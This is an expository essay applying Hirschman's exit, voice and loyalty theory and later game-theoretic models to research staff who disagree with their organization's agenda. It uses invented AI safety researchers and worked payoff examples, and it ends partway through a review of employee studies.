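# Exit, voice and loyalty among research staff who disagree with their organization's agenda

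## What did Hirschman claim, and what do his terms mean for a researcher?

Exit, voice and loyalty are the terms of the economist Albert O. Hirschman's theory of how people respond when an organization they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. He set it out in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States*. Scholars have since applied the theory to emigration, political parties, public services, personal relationships and jobs, and by 2020 Google Scholar listed more than 30,000 works that cite the book.

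Research organizations are a difficult case for the theory. Suppose a scientist who has worked at a laboratory for some years comes to think that it is putting its people and money into the wrong line of research. Here, the organization's agenda means that line of research and the priorities behind it. She can look for another job, try to get the agenda changed, or carry on and keep her opinion to herself. Some people in her position end up arguing for the agenda they once doubted. Her prospects elsewhere presumably affect which of these she does, but it is hard to say how. Someone with nowhere to go has more reason to fight for improvement, but also more to lose by annoying her employer.

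### The argument of 1970

Hirschman assumed that every organization sometimes lapses, and that the people in charge can repair many of the lapses if they notice in time. He described two ways they come to notice. One is exit, when customers stop buying, members resign or employees quit. The other is voice, any attempt to change the organization's course rather than escape it, which in his words can run "from faint grumbling to violent protest". People can exit privately, without explaining why or finding allies, whereas voice takes time, often requires allies, and has an uncertain result.

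Hirschman argued that economists tended to overlook voice and political scientists tended to overlook exit. His example of an economist was Milton Friedman, who had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views by moving a child from one school to another, instead of working through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might naively suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

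Managers learn less from exit than from voice. When a family withdraws a child from a school, the head teacher learns that one family was unhappy, but not why. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up article with the same title as his book, Hirschman (1980, first published in 1974) contrasted the detail that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Managers may not even learn that anyone is unhappy. If three carmakers all build unsafe cars, unhappy buyers switch among them, and each firm gains new customers about as fast as it loses old ones.

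An organization can do well by attending to either exit or voice, provided it is the one its members use. A firm with many competitors can watch its sales and investigate any fall. A monopoly, whose members cannot leave, needs a channel for complaints. Hirschman thought the worst trouble came in between, where enough of the complainers leave to weaken voice but too few to alarm management. He later described the relation between the two as hydraulic, because pressure that escapes through exit is no longer there to drive voice.

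By "loyalty" Hirschman means an attachment to the organization that makes a member slower to leave it. It is a feeling that affects the choice between leaving and speaking up, though readers of the title often take it for a third option. *Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, opens with General James Mattis, who served for two years as Donald Trump's defense secretary despite profound disagreements with the president's foreign policy, and finally resigned over them. Hirschman argues that loyalty is useful because it delays departure. A member who would otherwise have left at the first disappointment stays, keeps her stake in the organization, and works to get it repaired, which gives managers time to respond before they lose the people who could tell them what is wrong. Loyalty does the most good when members have a close substitute to go to, since nothing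 else then keeps them from leaving. It must also have a limit, since managers listen to a loyal member partly because she might one day leave.

### The first to leave

Hirschman noticed that when quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who valued the goods most, whereas when a price rises, the first to leave are generally those who barely thought the goods worth buying. His main example was a public school that gets worse while there is a better, fee-charging private school nearby.

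To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the public school rates 10 for quality, and the private school rates 12 and charges $1,000. One parent would pay $300 for each extra point of quality, and another would pay $50. At first both keep their children in the public school, because two extra points are worth only $600 to the first parent and $100 to the second. Then the public school slips to 7. The private school is now five points better, which is worth $1,500 to the first parent and $250 to the second, so the first parent leaves. The public school has lost the parent most able to identify its failures and most likely to complain about them. Hirschman concluded that in such cases a tight monopoly might be better for the school than partial competition, though it might not be better for the child.

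The result depends on what the alternative is like. If the only other school were cheaper and worse, the parent who cared less about quality would be the first to take it. For researchers, the soundness of the agenda corresponds to the school's quality, and lost pay or security to its fee. Where a rival organization has a better agenda but pays less, the researcher who cares most about the agenda leaves first, and her old employer keeps the people who care least. Where the outside jobs pay more but have nothing to do with the problem she cares about, she stays and her less concerned colleagues leave. Under the theory, then, whether critics leave a research organization early depends on which other jobs are available.

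An organization may also be pleased to see its critics go. Hirschman drew attention to the lazy monopolist, which prefers a quiet life, whereas economists usually worry about monopolists that exploit their customers for profit. A little competition makes life easier for a lazy monopolist by drawing away its most troublesome customers. Officials at the failing school may likewise find their work easier once the complaining parents have gone, especially if the school's budget does not depend on those parents' children. In politics, Hirschman saw something close to a "conspiracy in restraint of voice" in Latin America, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile and neighboring republics were generous with asylum.

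A research director with secure funding can be in the same position. If three persistent critics resign, planning meetings get shorter, and the director can fill the posts with people who applied because they liked the agenda. Each departure makes the next objection less likely. But the work suffers if the critics were also the people who could do it, and a laboratory that depends on a few rare skills can tolerate far fewer such losses than a school can.

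Hirschman had argued that voice usually falls as exit rises, but in 1993 he described a case in which exit prompted voice. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of emigrants led people who wanted to stay to demand change in the streets. In a laboratory, the equivalent would be a resignation that prompts colleagues to ask publicly, for the first time, whether the person who left was right.

### Two choices instead of one

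Hirschman often wrote as if a dissatisfied member had to pick between exit and voice. The political philosopher Brian Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, a critique of the book's internal logic, objected that this runs two decisions together. One is whether to leave or stay, the other whether to speak or keep silent, and a person can combine them in any way she likes. That gives four outcomes:

| | Keeps silent | Speaks up |
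|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | She goes on working on the agenda, raises no doubts in planning meetings, and perhaps hopes that the results will settle the matter. | She writes to the research director, arguing that half the team should move to a different problem. |
| **Leaves** | She takes a post elsewhere and tells her colleagues that she wanted to live nearer her family. | She resigns and publishes an essay on why she expects the agenda to fail. |

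Hirschman's either/or choice between exit and voice obscures two cells, the top left and the bottom right. Quiet staying means remaining without pressing the disagreement, for whatever reason. The person may be hopeful, frightened, busy, or waiting for somebody else to speak first, and these look much alike from outside. Several later studies of employees call the hopeful kind "loyalty", which is easily confused with Hirschman's use of the word for attachment. Staying but withdrawing effort or interest is neglect, a response that the psychologists Caryl Rusbult and Dan Farrell added to the original three.

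Public exit means leaving an organization and criticizing it openly. It belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, along with milder acts such as a frank resignation letter that only the management reads. Hirschman argued that people have a reason to criticize an organization after leaving if they cannot escape the effects of what it produces. A customer who changes her brand of soap has no further interest in the old one, but parents who move their children to a private school still live in a town where the public school educates most of their neighbors. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a safety program is failing will live with the consequences wherever she works, so she has a reason to keep arguing after she leaves.

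The table leaves out one response, defending the agenda, which means arguing for it or rating it more highly after having doubted it. Someone who does this stays and speaks up, as with voice, but for the agenda rather than against it. An observer who arrives late cannot easily tell her from a colleague who always believed in the agenda, so any claim that someone has changed her mind needs evidence of what she thought before. People also move between cells of the table. A researcher may write two memos, get no answer, fall silent for a year and then resign publicly. A study that observes her only during the silent year will classify her as content with the agenda or reluctantly accepting it.

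Barry was also harsh about loyalty, calling it an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome. We might call a researcher loyal because she stays and argues despite good offers elsewhere, and say that a colleague with equally good offers was not loyal because he left at once. But if that behavior is our only evidence of loyalty, loyalty doesn't explain it. The solution is to measure loyalty separately, for instance by asking people how they feel about the organization before the dispute begins. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, came to a similar view of the whole framework after reviewing thirty years of work on it. They found the results "somewhat disappointing" compared with the original insight, and blamed the framework for looking simpler than it is. They argued that nobody can test how exit, voice and loyalty affect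 one another without first separating the different kinds of each.

### Exit and voice in a research job

A researcher can leave a project, an organization or a field. In an internal transfer, she moves to another project under the same employer. She gives up little, since she keeps her salary and colleagues, and she may escape work she thinks is pointless. But the agenda stays the same, and managers can easily attribute her move to a change of interests. Exit proper means leaving the organization, which takes her away from the agenda only if she can find an employer with a different one. If every laboratory in the field has the same agenda, she is in the position of the car buyer who must choose among three unsafe makes. She can then get away from the agenda only by leaving the field, which usually means giving up most of what she has learned to do.

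Voice comes in many grades, as Hirschman's phrase suggests. Asking a question in a planning meeting carries almost no risk. A memo to the research director puts the disagreement on record under the researcher's name. A researcher may also ask for an internal review, in which colleagues who do not work on the agenda compare its results with what its proponents promised. Criticism published as a paper or an essay reaches outsiders, including the funders, and most employers will regard it quite differently from a memo. A joint letter spreads the risk over many signatories and is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, but somebody has to organize it, and signing late is safer than signing early. Studies that group all these acts as "speaking up" can mislead, since a person who asks questions every week may never sign a letter.

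Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, and employees differ from them in two ways. A customer weighs the certainty of exit against the uncertain prospect that the product will improve. An employee often knows what staying is like but not what a new job would be like. Managers also have authority over staff that shops don't have over customers, and they may see criticism as disloyal or disruptive. In that case, an employee who is attached to the organization may keep quiet because of that attachment, whereas Hirschman expected loyalty to encourage people to speak up.

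However, Hirschman later came to think that he had exaggerated the cost of voice. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake. In the follow-up article, he argued that working for a public cause is often "the next best thing" to seeing it succeed, so time spent on it may not feel like a cost. He expected this wherever the public interest is involved. For example, customers who dislike the taste of a food will buy another, but they will complain if it endangers health. His best evidence was how American universities behaved as shareholders. Investors who disliked a company's management had traditionally sold their shares, but when the complaint was about pollution or racial discrimination, the universities generally kept theirs and tried to change the company's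 policy. By the same reasoning, we would expect a researcher who thinks an agenda merely dull to leave quietly, and one who thinks it dangerous to argue. But the researcher may risk their livelihood by arguing, while a university does not risk its own by voting its shares.

### Decline and disagreement

In most of Hirschman's 1970 book, members agree about what good quality is but differ in how much they mind losing it. Nobody prefers a worse school, for example. Research organizations decline in this sense too. Other groups can't reproduce a laboratory's experiments, its code becomes sloppy, or its computing budget runs out halfway through the year. Once told about these problems, the director regrets them as much as anyone else does.

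A disputed agenda is different, because some members want exactly what others deplore. Hirschman took up this case in chapter 6, where an organization chooses a position along a range, as a party does between left and right, and any move that pleases one group displeases another. He expected members at the far end, who have nowhere else to go, to make themselves heard, but political scientists who later built formal models of his framework concluded that voice has no force without the power to leave. When a researcher objects to a disputed agenda, the director does not think that anything has gone wrong, so she has no lapse to bring to his notice. Her arguments also meet counterarguments from colleagues who joined for the sake of the agenda and may know it better than she does. If she leaves, even a diligent director may be relieved, because he can honestly believe that the laboratory's people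 and its work are now better matched.

A researcher who disagrees with the agenda may also be wrong. Someone who complains that a roof leaks is nearly always right, but the evidence that would decide between two research agendas may be ten years away, and talented people have often been sure of opposite things. A researcher can reasonably stay and keep quiet because she doubts her own judgment, or come to accept the agenda because the arguments for it persuade her. To treat every silent critic as intimidated and every convert as self-deceived is to assume that the critics had the better case.

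Hirschman's follow-up article bears on this uncertainty, though his example was day care. Parents wanted day care before anyone knew how to provide it well, so providers were as ignorant as their customers and had to be educated. A detailed complaint helps greatly with that, while a departure is nearly useless. He thought this situation was typical of fields where the wish to solve a problem has run ahead of the understanding of it, and in those fields he both expected and recommended voice. Much research on urgent problems fits that description. His recommendation is sounder than his expectation, because uncertainty makes criticism more valuable to an organization but also makes the critic less sure of her ground and gives the director more room to disagree with her.

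The two cases can overlap. If an agenda that half the staff supported produces nothing for five years, even its supporters may call it a failure, and the early critics' complaint then looks like a report of decline. People often disagree about which case they are in, with a critic saying that the program has failed on its own terms and its leader saying that the critic never liked it.

### What makes an exit option good or poor

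A person's exit option is the best alternative she has to staying, counting pay, work, reputation and what she must give up on leaving. For a researcher it depends mostly on the following:

- whether her skills are of use elsewhere, or tied to one organization's methods and software
- whether she has a publication record that outsiders can read, or has done her best work in internal reports
- how many other employers want such work, and whether their agendas are any more to her liking
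- how much unvested equity she holds, that is, shares or options which the employer has promised and which she forfeits by leaving before a set date
- what legal restrictions she is under, such as a clause against joining a competitor, a duty of confidentiality, or a work visa that depends on her present employer

Some items on the list affect one kind of exit but not another. A promise never to disparage a former employer doesn't stop a researcher from taking a new job, but it can strongly discourage public exit. Equity that vests next spring gives her a reason to stay until then, but not afterwards.

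In 1970 Hirschman assumed that people generally lost nothing by exit unless they were loyal, and he later said that he had taken this too much for granted. He drew his correction from trade between firms. A manufacturer that buys a specialized part may spend much time and money teaching the supplier to make it, and would have to do so again with a new supplier. If the supplier has shared the expense, it loses its investment too. Both therefore have a reason to talk before they part when problems arise. A researcher who has spent four years learning a laboratory's private methods has made a similar investment, and so has the laboratory that taught her. Her investment makes leaving less attractive to her, but the laboratory also has some reason to hear her out because of what it has invested, even if it knows that she is unlikely to leave.

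Ruth and Anton are invented researchers who have the same disagreement with their employer but very different exit options. They work for a company laboratory that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its founders have put most of the staff on interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. Ruth and Anton are equally fond of the laboratory, but both have concluded that interpretability will not yield usable safeguards in time and that half the staff should move to testing AI systems before their release. Several able colleagues think they are mistaken, so this is a dispute over the agenda rather than a decline.

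Ruth has eight published papers, and any AI employer can use her skills. All her shares have vested, no contract limits where she may work next, and in the past month a university group and a rival laboratory have both offered her jobs where she could do the testing work. Anton's results are in internal reports that the company does not release. He is an expert in software that nobody else uses, his work permit depends on his employer, and a large block of his shares vests in eighteen months. The only opening he has found is a general programming job outside safety research, so leaving the organization would mean leaving the field.

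Suppose Ruth and Anton could each put everything that matters to them on one scale. Staying under the present agenda is worth 100 to both, and staying under a changed agenda would be worth 130. Ruth's exit option is worth 110 and Anton's is worth 60. Ruth would therefore most like the agenda to change, but would rather leave than stay under the present one. If she tells the research director this, she makes a credible threat, meaning one that the organization expects her to carry out, because she would be better off leaving than staying as things are. Anton would lose 40 by leaving, so a director who knows about his permit and shares will not believe the same threat from him. The director may give way to Ruth because he needs her, or he may let her go because he has long found her tiresome.

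## In theory, do poor exit options make staff speak up or fall silent?

Anton cannot credibly threaten to leave, but he objects to the agenda as strongly as Ruth does and will probably have to live with it for longer. Theorists disagree about what someone in his position will do. Hirschman expected him to argue harder than Ruth, because argument is the only means he has left. Political scientists who built formal models of Hirschman's framework mostly concluded that he will gain little by arguing, and in the starkest model he keeps quiet because he knows this. A more recent view is that people have influence when they can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and that people in between have the least.

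These answers partly concern different things, since members can speak up without the organization changing course. A theory that correctly predicts who speaks up can still be wrong about who influences the organization.

### The captive member

In chapter 6 of his book, Hirschman argued that party members with nowhere else to go will use voice with special energy. He was disputing a model of party competition named after Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs, in which voters' opinions run from left to right and each voter supports the nearest party. In that model, two parties will both move toward the middle, where voters might defect, and take their own extremes for granted because people there have nowhere else to go. In a follow-up article, Hirschman pointed out that the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater for president in 1964 and the Democrats nominated George McGovern in 1972. In both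 cases, the members farthest from the center got their candidate.

A change of agenda would take Anton from 100 to 130, a gain of 30. Ruth would gain only 20, because without the change she would leave for something worth 110. Anton therefore has the stronger motive to press for the change. Hirschman's conclusion follows only if we also assume that a stronger motive leads to more effort, and that effort gets results.

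Both assumptions are doubtful. Anton can stay and say nothing, as Barry pointed out, and he may do so hoping that his colleagues will argue for him. Hirschman remarked that people who seem apathetic often care considerably about an issue but expect someone else to take it up. The party members who chose Goldwater and McGovern could vote at a convention, but research staff rarely vote on the agenda, so Anton would have to influence the director in some other way.

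Some evidence suggests that people speak up more when they cannot leave. Orbell and Uno surveyed residents of Columbus, Ohio, in 1966 about problems in their neighborhoods. Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to respond with political action. Hirschman attributed this to segregated housing, which left black families with fewer places to move to. He also cited J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy before the First World War, in which the socialist vote and labor militancy were higher in provinces with less emigration. MacDonald explained the pattern by differences in land tenure and farming, so emigration itself may not have reduced militancy. Neither result shows whether the people who stayed and protested got what they wanted.

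Many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly accepted long delays in their wages instead of striking. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, noted that the delays were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labor market. If people speak up more when they can't easily leave, as the captive-member argument holds, these workers should have been among the most vocal in the country. Gehlbach suggested that they kept quiet partly because their employers had little to fear from losing them, so they expected to win little by organizing.

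### A game between a researcher and her employer

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) worked out when this kind of silence is rational. Their game is between a citizen and a government, but it also fits a researcher and her employer. It begins after the organization has taken something from the researcher that is worth 1 to each of them. Suppose the director has moved some posts from the researcher's testing project to interpretability.

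E is the value of her exit option relative to staying and saying nothing, which counts as 0. c is what she loses by speaking up. L is what the organization gains by keeping her, apart from the disputed posts.

The staff member moves first, and can leave, stay and say nothing, or speak up. If she speaks up, the organization either gives way or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

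| What happens | Researcher gets | Organization gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays quietly | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks up and the organization gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks up, the organization ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks up, the organization ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back. Take E = 0.5, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5. If the researcher speaks up and the organization ignores her, she gets 0.3 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she would leave. The organization can foresee this. It gets 1.5 by giving way, since it keeps her but returns the posts, and only 1 by ignoring her, since it keeps the posts but loses her, so it would give way. The researcher can foresee that in turn, so she speaks up, which gets her 0.8, compared with 0.5 from leaving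 at once and 0 from staying quietly.

The next table repeats these steps for other values of E and L, with c still at 0.2.

| E | L | If the organization ignored her, she would | So the organization would | Speaking up gives her | Leaving at once gives her | Staying quietly gives her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | leave (0.3 against −0.2) | give way (1.5 against 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | She speaks up and wins |
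| −0.5 | 1.5 | stay (−0.2 against −0.7) | ignore her (2.5 against 1.5) | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | She stays quietly |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | leave (0.7 against −0.2) | give way (1.5 against 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | She leaves at once |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | leave (0.3 against −0.2) | ignore her (1 against 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | She leaves at once |

When E is −0.5, the researcher wants the posts back just as much and the organization needs her just as much, but she says nothing. The organization would ignore her because she would stay anyway, so arguing would only lower her payoff by 0.2. When E is 0.9, she could win the argument, but the outside job is worth more to her than winning, once the 0.2 she loses by arguing is subtracted. When L falls to 0.5, the organization would rather have the posts than keep her, so her threat to leave would not bring them back, even though it is credible.

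In general, speaking up is worthwhile in this game only if E is above 0 but no higher than 1 − c, and L is above 1. Ruth and Anton fit on the same scale if we count the present agenda as 0 instead of 100, and the 30 points between it and a changed agenda as 1. Ruth's exit option is then worth 1/3 and Anton's is worth −4/3. Ruth speaks up and wins if the director would rather keep her than keep the disputed posts. Anton says nothing because his exit option is worth less than 0.

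Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave based on how effectively they expect to use voice. Clark and colleagues replied that he had this backwards, because voice is effective only when people might leave. They disagree partly because Hirschman's managers have lapsed by accident and want to know about it, whereas in the game the organization took the posts on purpose and already knows that the researcher minds.

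Clark and colleagues call quiet staying "loyalty" and count neglect as a form of exit, since someone who withdraws effort has accepted the change and adjusted to it. If Anton can keep his salary and work permit while giving the agenda half his attention, he may prefer that to working on it wholeheartedly. He could then credibly threaten to withdraw effort after all, though the organization might respond by dismissing him.

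### Why silence is hard to interpret

In an extended version of the game, the organization first decides whether to take the posts. It does not take them if it needs the researcher and her threat to leave is credible, because it foresees that it would have to return them or lose her. Powerful people may therefore never need to complain. Clark and colleagues give the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Someone who counted complaints in Ruth and Anton's laboratory might find none from Ruth, because the director had anticipated her wishes, and none from Anton, because he expected the director to ignore him.

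Staff sometimes complain in vain. This never happens in the basic game, where they speak up only if they expect to succeed. Clark and colleagues explain these failed complaints by assuming that the researcher doesn't know how much the organization needs her. With E = 0.5 and c = 0.2, speaking up gives her 0.8 if it needs her and 0.3 if it doesn't, compared with 0.5 for leaving at once. Speaking up is therefore worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the organization needs her. Some researchers who speak up will find that it doesn't, and their complaints will fail.

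### More voice, less influence

In Gehlbach's model, staff with poor exit options may be the most likely to organize and still get less than their mobile colleagues. A leader and a group of identical members divide a benefit worth 1. The members would get m by leaving, and the leader would have d left if they all went. Because m + d is less than 1, both sides always prefer some division to a departure. If the members have not organized, the leader offers them exactly m, just enough to keep them. If they organize, they lose w but get m plus half of what both sides together save by avoiding a departure, or (1 − m − d)/2. They organize if that half is greater than w.

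Suppose that d and w are both 0.2. Staff with a good exit option, m = 0.6, get 0.6 if they don't organize. If they do, they get 0.7 minus the 0.2 that organizing takes, which leaves 0.5, so they don't organize. Staff with a poor exit option, m = 0.1, get 0.1 if they don't organize and 0.25 if they do (0.45 minus 0.2), so they organize. As Hirschman expected, the staff with the poor option speak up, but they still end up with less than the staff with the good option get by staying silent.

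If the director would lose little when the staff with m = 0.1 left (d = 0.8), those staff would gain only 0.05 by organizing, so they keep quiet, like the Russian workers.

Anton does better in Gehlbach's model than in the game of Clark and colleagues, where the organization can ignore someone who is better off staying than leaving. Gehlbach's leader has already reduced what unorganized members get until they hardly care whether they stay, which makes it more plausible that they would walk out together. This assumption fits wages better than research agendas, because a director can cut each person's pay separately but can't make the agenda slightly worse for each researcher until she is about to leave. I expect Clark and colleagues' simpler game to be the better guide for a single researcher in a dispute over the agenda, though Gehlbach's model may be better for a large group with the same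 skills and the same complaint.

Gehlbach also gives a more precise account of loyalty, which Barry thought too vague to explain anything. Attachment to an organization can act as a tax on exit, which lowers m, or as a subsidy to voice, which lowers w. Either can lead members to organize, but the tax leaves them worse off because the leader can concede less to people who hate to leave. The subsidy can leave them better off. Anton may gain if his fondness for the laboratory makes him feel that he ought to speak, but if it only makes him dread leaving, the director gains.

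In this model, a leader whose interests conflict with those of the staff always does better when it is hard for them to organize. Making it hard to leave lets him concede less, but it also makes the staff more likely to organize. He may therefore prefer to discourage criticism and let people leave.

### Influence at both extremes

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a 2022 political science article, accepts that people have influence when they can leave easily, but argues that they can also have it when leaving is hard. It begins with how people come to act together, a problem the formal models set aside. Clark and colleagues assumed that a group could already act together, and Gehlbach assumed that members would organize whenever it was worthwhile. But people who are trapped together may find it easier to organize than people who can leave.

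One reason poor exit options might make people speak up comes from the political scientist Luis Medina, who imagined a dictator wondering whether he could safely raise water fees fivefold. Everyone needs water and nobody can move away to buy it more cheaply, so a sudden rise hurts everyone at once. Each person then has more reason to protest and to expect others to join. Also, people who stay in one place for years come to know and trust each other, which makes it easier to draw them into a joint effort.

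The article then explains why a ruler might listen to the crowd before it is strong enough to overthrow him. Even a greedy ruler does not want to ruin the people he taxes, but he does not know how much they can bear. He can raise the fee in steps and stop at the first signs of protest. Ahmed and Stasavage, cited in the article, found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where they could not easily tell how much tax the peasants could afford. An elected government has still more reason to listen, since it wants voters to prosper and reelect it.

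When leaving is hard but not impossible, people can't readily threaten to quit, and they aren't desperate enough to act together, so many stay silent. Their influence is therefore high when leaving is very easy, low across a wide middle range, and highest when leaving is impossible. This dip wouldn't show up in Hirschman's account, which treats leaving and speaking up as the only options, so that anyone who doesn't do one must do the other.

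Suppose that twenty staff at a laboratory share Anton's opinion and his lack of prospects. A letter with fifteen signatures would be fairly safe to sign and hard to ignore, but a letter with three would mostly expose the signatories. All twenty would therefore sign if they expected many signatures, and none would if they expected few. Either outcome is stable, and the same group could end up in either. A shock, such as the sudden closure of the only testing project, might move them from silence to a letter.

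I think the argument is weaker for employees than for citizens. The article's curve comes from reasoning rather than data, and its author called for experiments and observational studies to test it. The curve assumes that speaking up doesn't become riskier as leaving becomes harder. For employees, it tends to, because losing a job hurts most when there is no other job to go to. A higher water fee also hurts everyone, while a disputed agenda divides the staff, and some of Anton's colleagues joined the laboratory because of its agenda. He can hope for a joint letter only if enough of his colleagues both agree with him and have poor exit options.

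### When an argument can persuade

*Taking Voice Seriously* criticizes both formal models for treating politics as zero-sum, meaning that one side gains only what the other loses. This description is not quite accurate. Gehlbach says explicitly that his model is not zero-sum, since both sides want to avoid exit, and in the game of Clark and colleagues the organization loses L when the researcher leaves. But the disputed benefit is zero-sum in both models, and no argument can change what either side wants.

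Research disagreements often break that assumption. Anton and the director both want safeguards that work in time. Suppose Anton shows that the laboratory's interpretability methods have repeatedly missed a dangerous flaw that a simple test finds. The director may then move the posts to testing without being threatened, because he expects better results from it and no longer regards the move as a loss.

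The premise is partly right, however. The director's reputation may depend on interpretability, and some of Anton's colleagues would lose their jobs if the money went elsewhere. A dispute can also be about values, such as how much harm to accept now to reduce a larger risk later. Evidence may settle part of such a dispute and leave the rest to bargaining.

We can add persuasion to the game as an illustration, though none of the published models includes it in this form. Let p be the probability that Anton's argument convinces the director, who would otherwise ignore him. If it does, Anton gets 0.8; otherwise he stays and gets −0.2. Speaking up therefore gets him p − 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for keeping quiet, so he should speak up if p is above 20 percent.

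A more mobile researcher has an exit option worth 0.5, but her organization does not need her enough to respond to a threat to leave. Speaking up gives her 0.8 if she persuades the director and 0.3 if she fails and then leaves, while leaving at once gives her 0.5. She therefore needs p, her chance of persuading the director, to be above 40 percent. If p is 30 percent, the captive researcher speaks up and the mobile one leaves. Hirschman expected this result, which depends entirely on p.

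The risk of dismissal has the opposite effect. If a failed argument has a one-in-ten chance of getting Anton dismissed, he needs p to be above about 29 percent, because dismissal would leave him with his exit option, which is worth minus four-thirds. If the risk is one in five, he needs about 37 percent, so a 30 percent chance is no longer enough. The same risk makes no difference to the mobile researcher, who would leave anyway after losing the argument. Poor prospects elsewhere give Anton a stronger reason to argue but also make arguing more dangerous for him, and the theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

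How likely staff are to persuade a director also depends on who is speaking. The director may suspect that Ruth is using the scientific dispute to bargain for a better position, while Anton may seem more sincere because he can't threaten to leave and has something to lose by speaking. But the director may listen to Ruth more carefully because two other employers want her.

### What Hirschman changed his mind about

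Hirschman later observed that people sometimes enjoy taking part in a public cause. We can include this in the game by letting c fall below zero. If c is −0.1, Anton gets 0.1 from speaking up, even when he is certain that the director will ignore him, and 0 from silence. Staff with no influence might then protest regularly, and we could not infer from their protests that they expected to succeed.

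Hirschman argued that because nobody knows how much protest it will take to change a policy, a person who feels strongly may make up for the uncertain result with the certainty of having taken part. He also thought that the taste for public action fluctuates much more than most tastes do, which would produce sudden bursts of protest. If he was right, staff at a laboratory might write many letters after an alarming event and then almost none for months, even though their exit options had not changed.

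His other revision came from East Germany, where exit had seemed to weaken voice for forty years. East Germans who reached the West automatically became citizens and kept their language and culture, and even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people emigrated each year. The regime also encouraged some of its most vocal opponents to leave. After the violent suppression of an uprising in 1953, there was little open opposition.

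The wave of emigration that Hirschman (1993) linked to the protests of 1989 began when Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. East Germany's ruling party then opened the Wall, and in December it began negotiating with the opposition.

Clark and colleagues regard East Germany as support for their game. Once people could leave, those who stayed could credibly threaten to do so, and the regime turned out to depend on them. In Gehlbach's model, a better exit option makes members less likely to organize, so the protests needed further explanation. Gehlbach suggested that protest became less risky at the same time, since the Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary. East Germany's new leaders also seemed more troubled by the exodus than their predecessors, which gave protesters more to gain. The departures may also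 have shown people how unhappy their neighbors had been, and that a state unable to keep its citizens from leaving might be unable to stop them from marching.

All these explanations fit the events, and we cannot tell from a single case how much each one mattered. But some evidence suggests that departures encourage protest only up to a point. A study by Pfaff and Kim, which Gehlbach cites, compared East German counties and municipalities. More emigration went with more protest where few people had left, but with less protest where many had. Pfaff (2006) later developed a theory of how exit and voice affect collective action in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*. In a laboratory, Anton may have nobody left to sign a letter with after ten resignations.

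By 1992 Hirschman accepted that the threat of exit by an important customer or group of members "may powerfully reinforce their voice". "Important" here corresponds to a high L in the game. His concession supports the bargaining theorists' account of Ruth, but it does not show what Anton will do.

### What would count against each theory

We can test these theories against each other only if we record separately whether people spoke up and whether the organization then changed course. We also need to compare people who object equally strongly. Otherwise, if the critics with good exit options have already left, those with good options who remain may be quiet because they like the agenda.

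| Theory | Prediction for staff with poor exit options | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hirschman's captive member | They speak up more than equally unhappy colleagues who could leave, and sometimes prevail. | They speak up less than those colleagues, even where criticism carries little risk. |
| Clark and colleagues | They keep quiet, and the organization ignores any who speak. | An organization repeatedly gives way to people who it knows would have stayed and gone on working as before. |
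| Gehlbach | They organize more often than mobile staff if their departure would hurt the organization, but win less. | Mobile staff organize more often, although organizing costs them the same and their departure would hurt the organization equally. |
| *Taking Voice Seriously* | They combine and win concessions when there is no way out, while staff with middling options win least. | Influence keeps falling as exit gets costlier, even where everyone is trapped and shares the complaint. |
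| Persuasion (the illustration above) | They speak up when they have a good chance of convincing the director and a failed argument is unlikely to cost them their jobs. | Strong new evidence changes neither who speaks nor what the director does. |

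## What do studies of employees show about exit options and speaking up?

Psychologists, management scholars and economists have tested parts of these theories on utility workers, restaurant staff, civil servants and people who complained to regulators. Employees with better jobs to go to usually report speaking up a little more than their colleagues, contrary to Hirschman's argument that people speak up more when they cannot easily leave. But employees who have invested more in their jobs, and would lose more by leaving, also report speaking up a little more. The effect of a poor exit option therefore seems to depend on whether it is poor because there are no good jobs elsewhere or because leaving means giving up a great deal. Few of these studies recorded whether the organization then changed course, so we learn more from them about who speaks up than about who gets results.

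### Four responses and three predictors

The most direct tests come from Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, who ran two experiments and a survey. They sorted the reactions of dissatisfied employees into four groups:

- exit, which covers quitting, transferring, looking for another job and thinking about quitting
- voice, which covers discussing problems with a supervisor or colleagues, suggesting solutions, going to a union and blowing the whistle
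- loyalty, which means waiting in the hope that things will improve, and supporting the organization meanwhile
- neglect, which means letting things get worse through lateness, absence, carelessness or loss of interest

Exit and voice are active responses to the problem, while loyalty and neglect are passive. Voice and loyalty are "constructive" because they preserve the relationship between employee and employer, whereas exit and neglect tend to end or weaken it. Rusbult and colleagues acknowledged that quitting might still benefit both parties.

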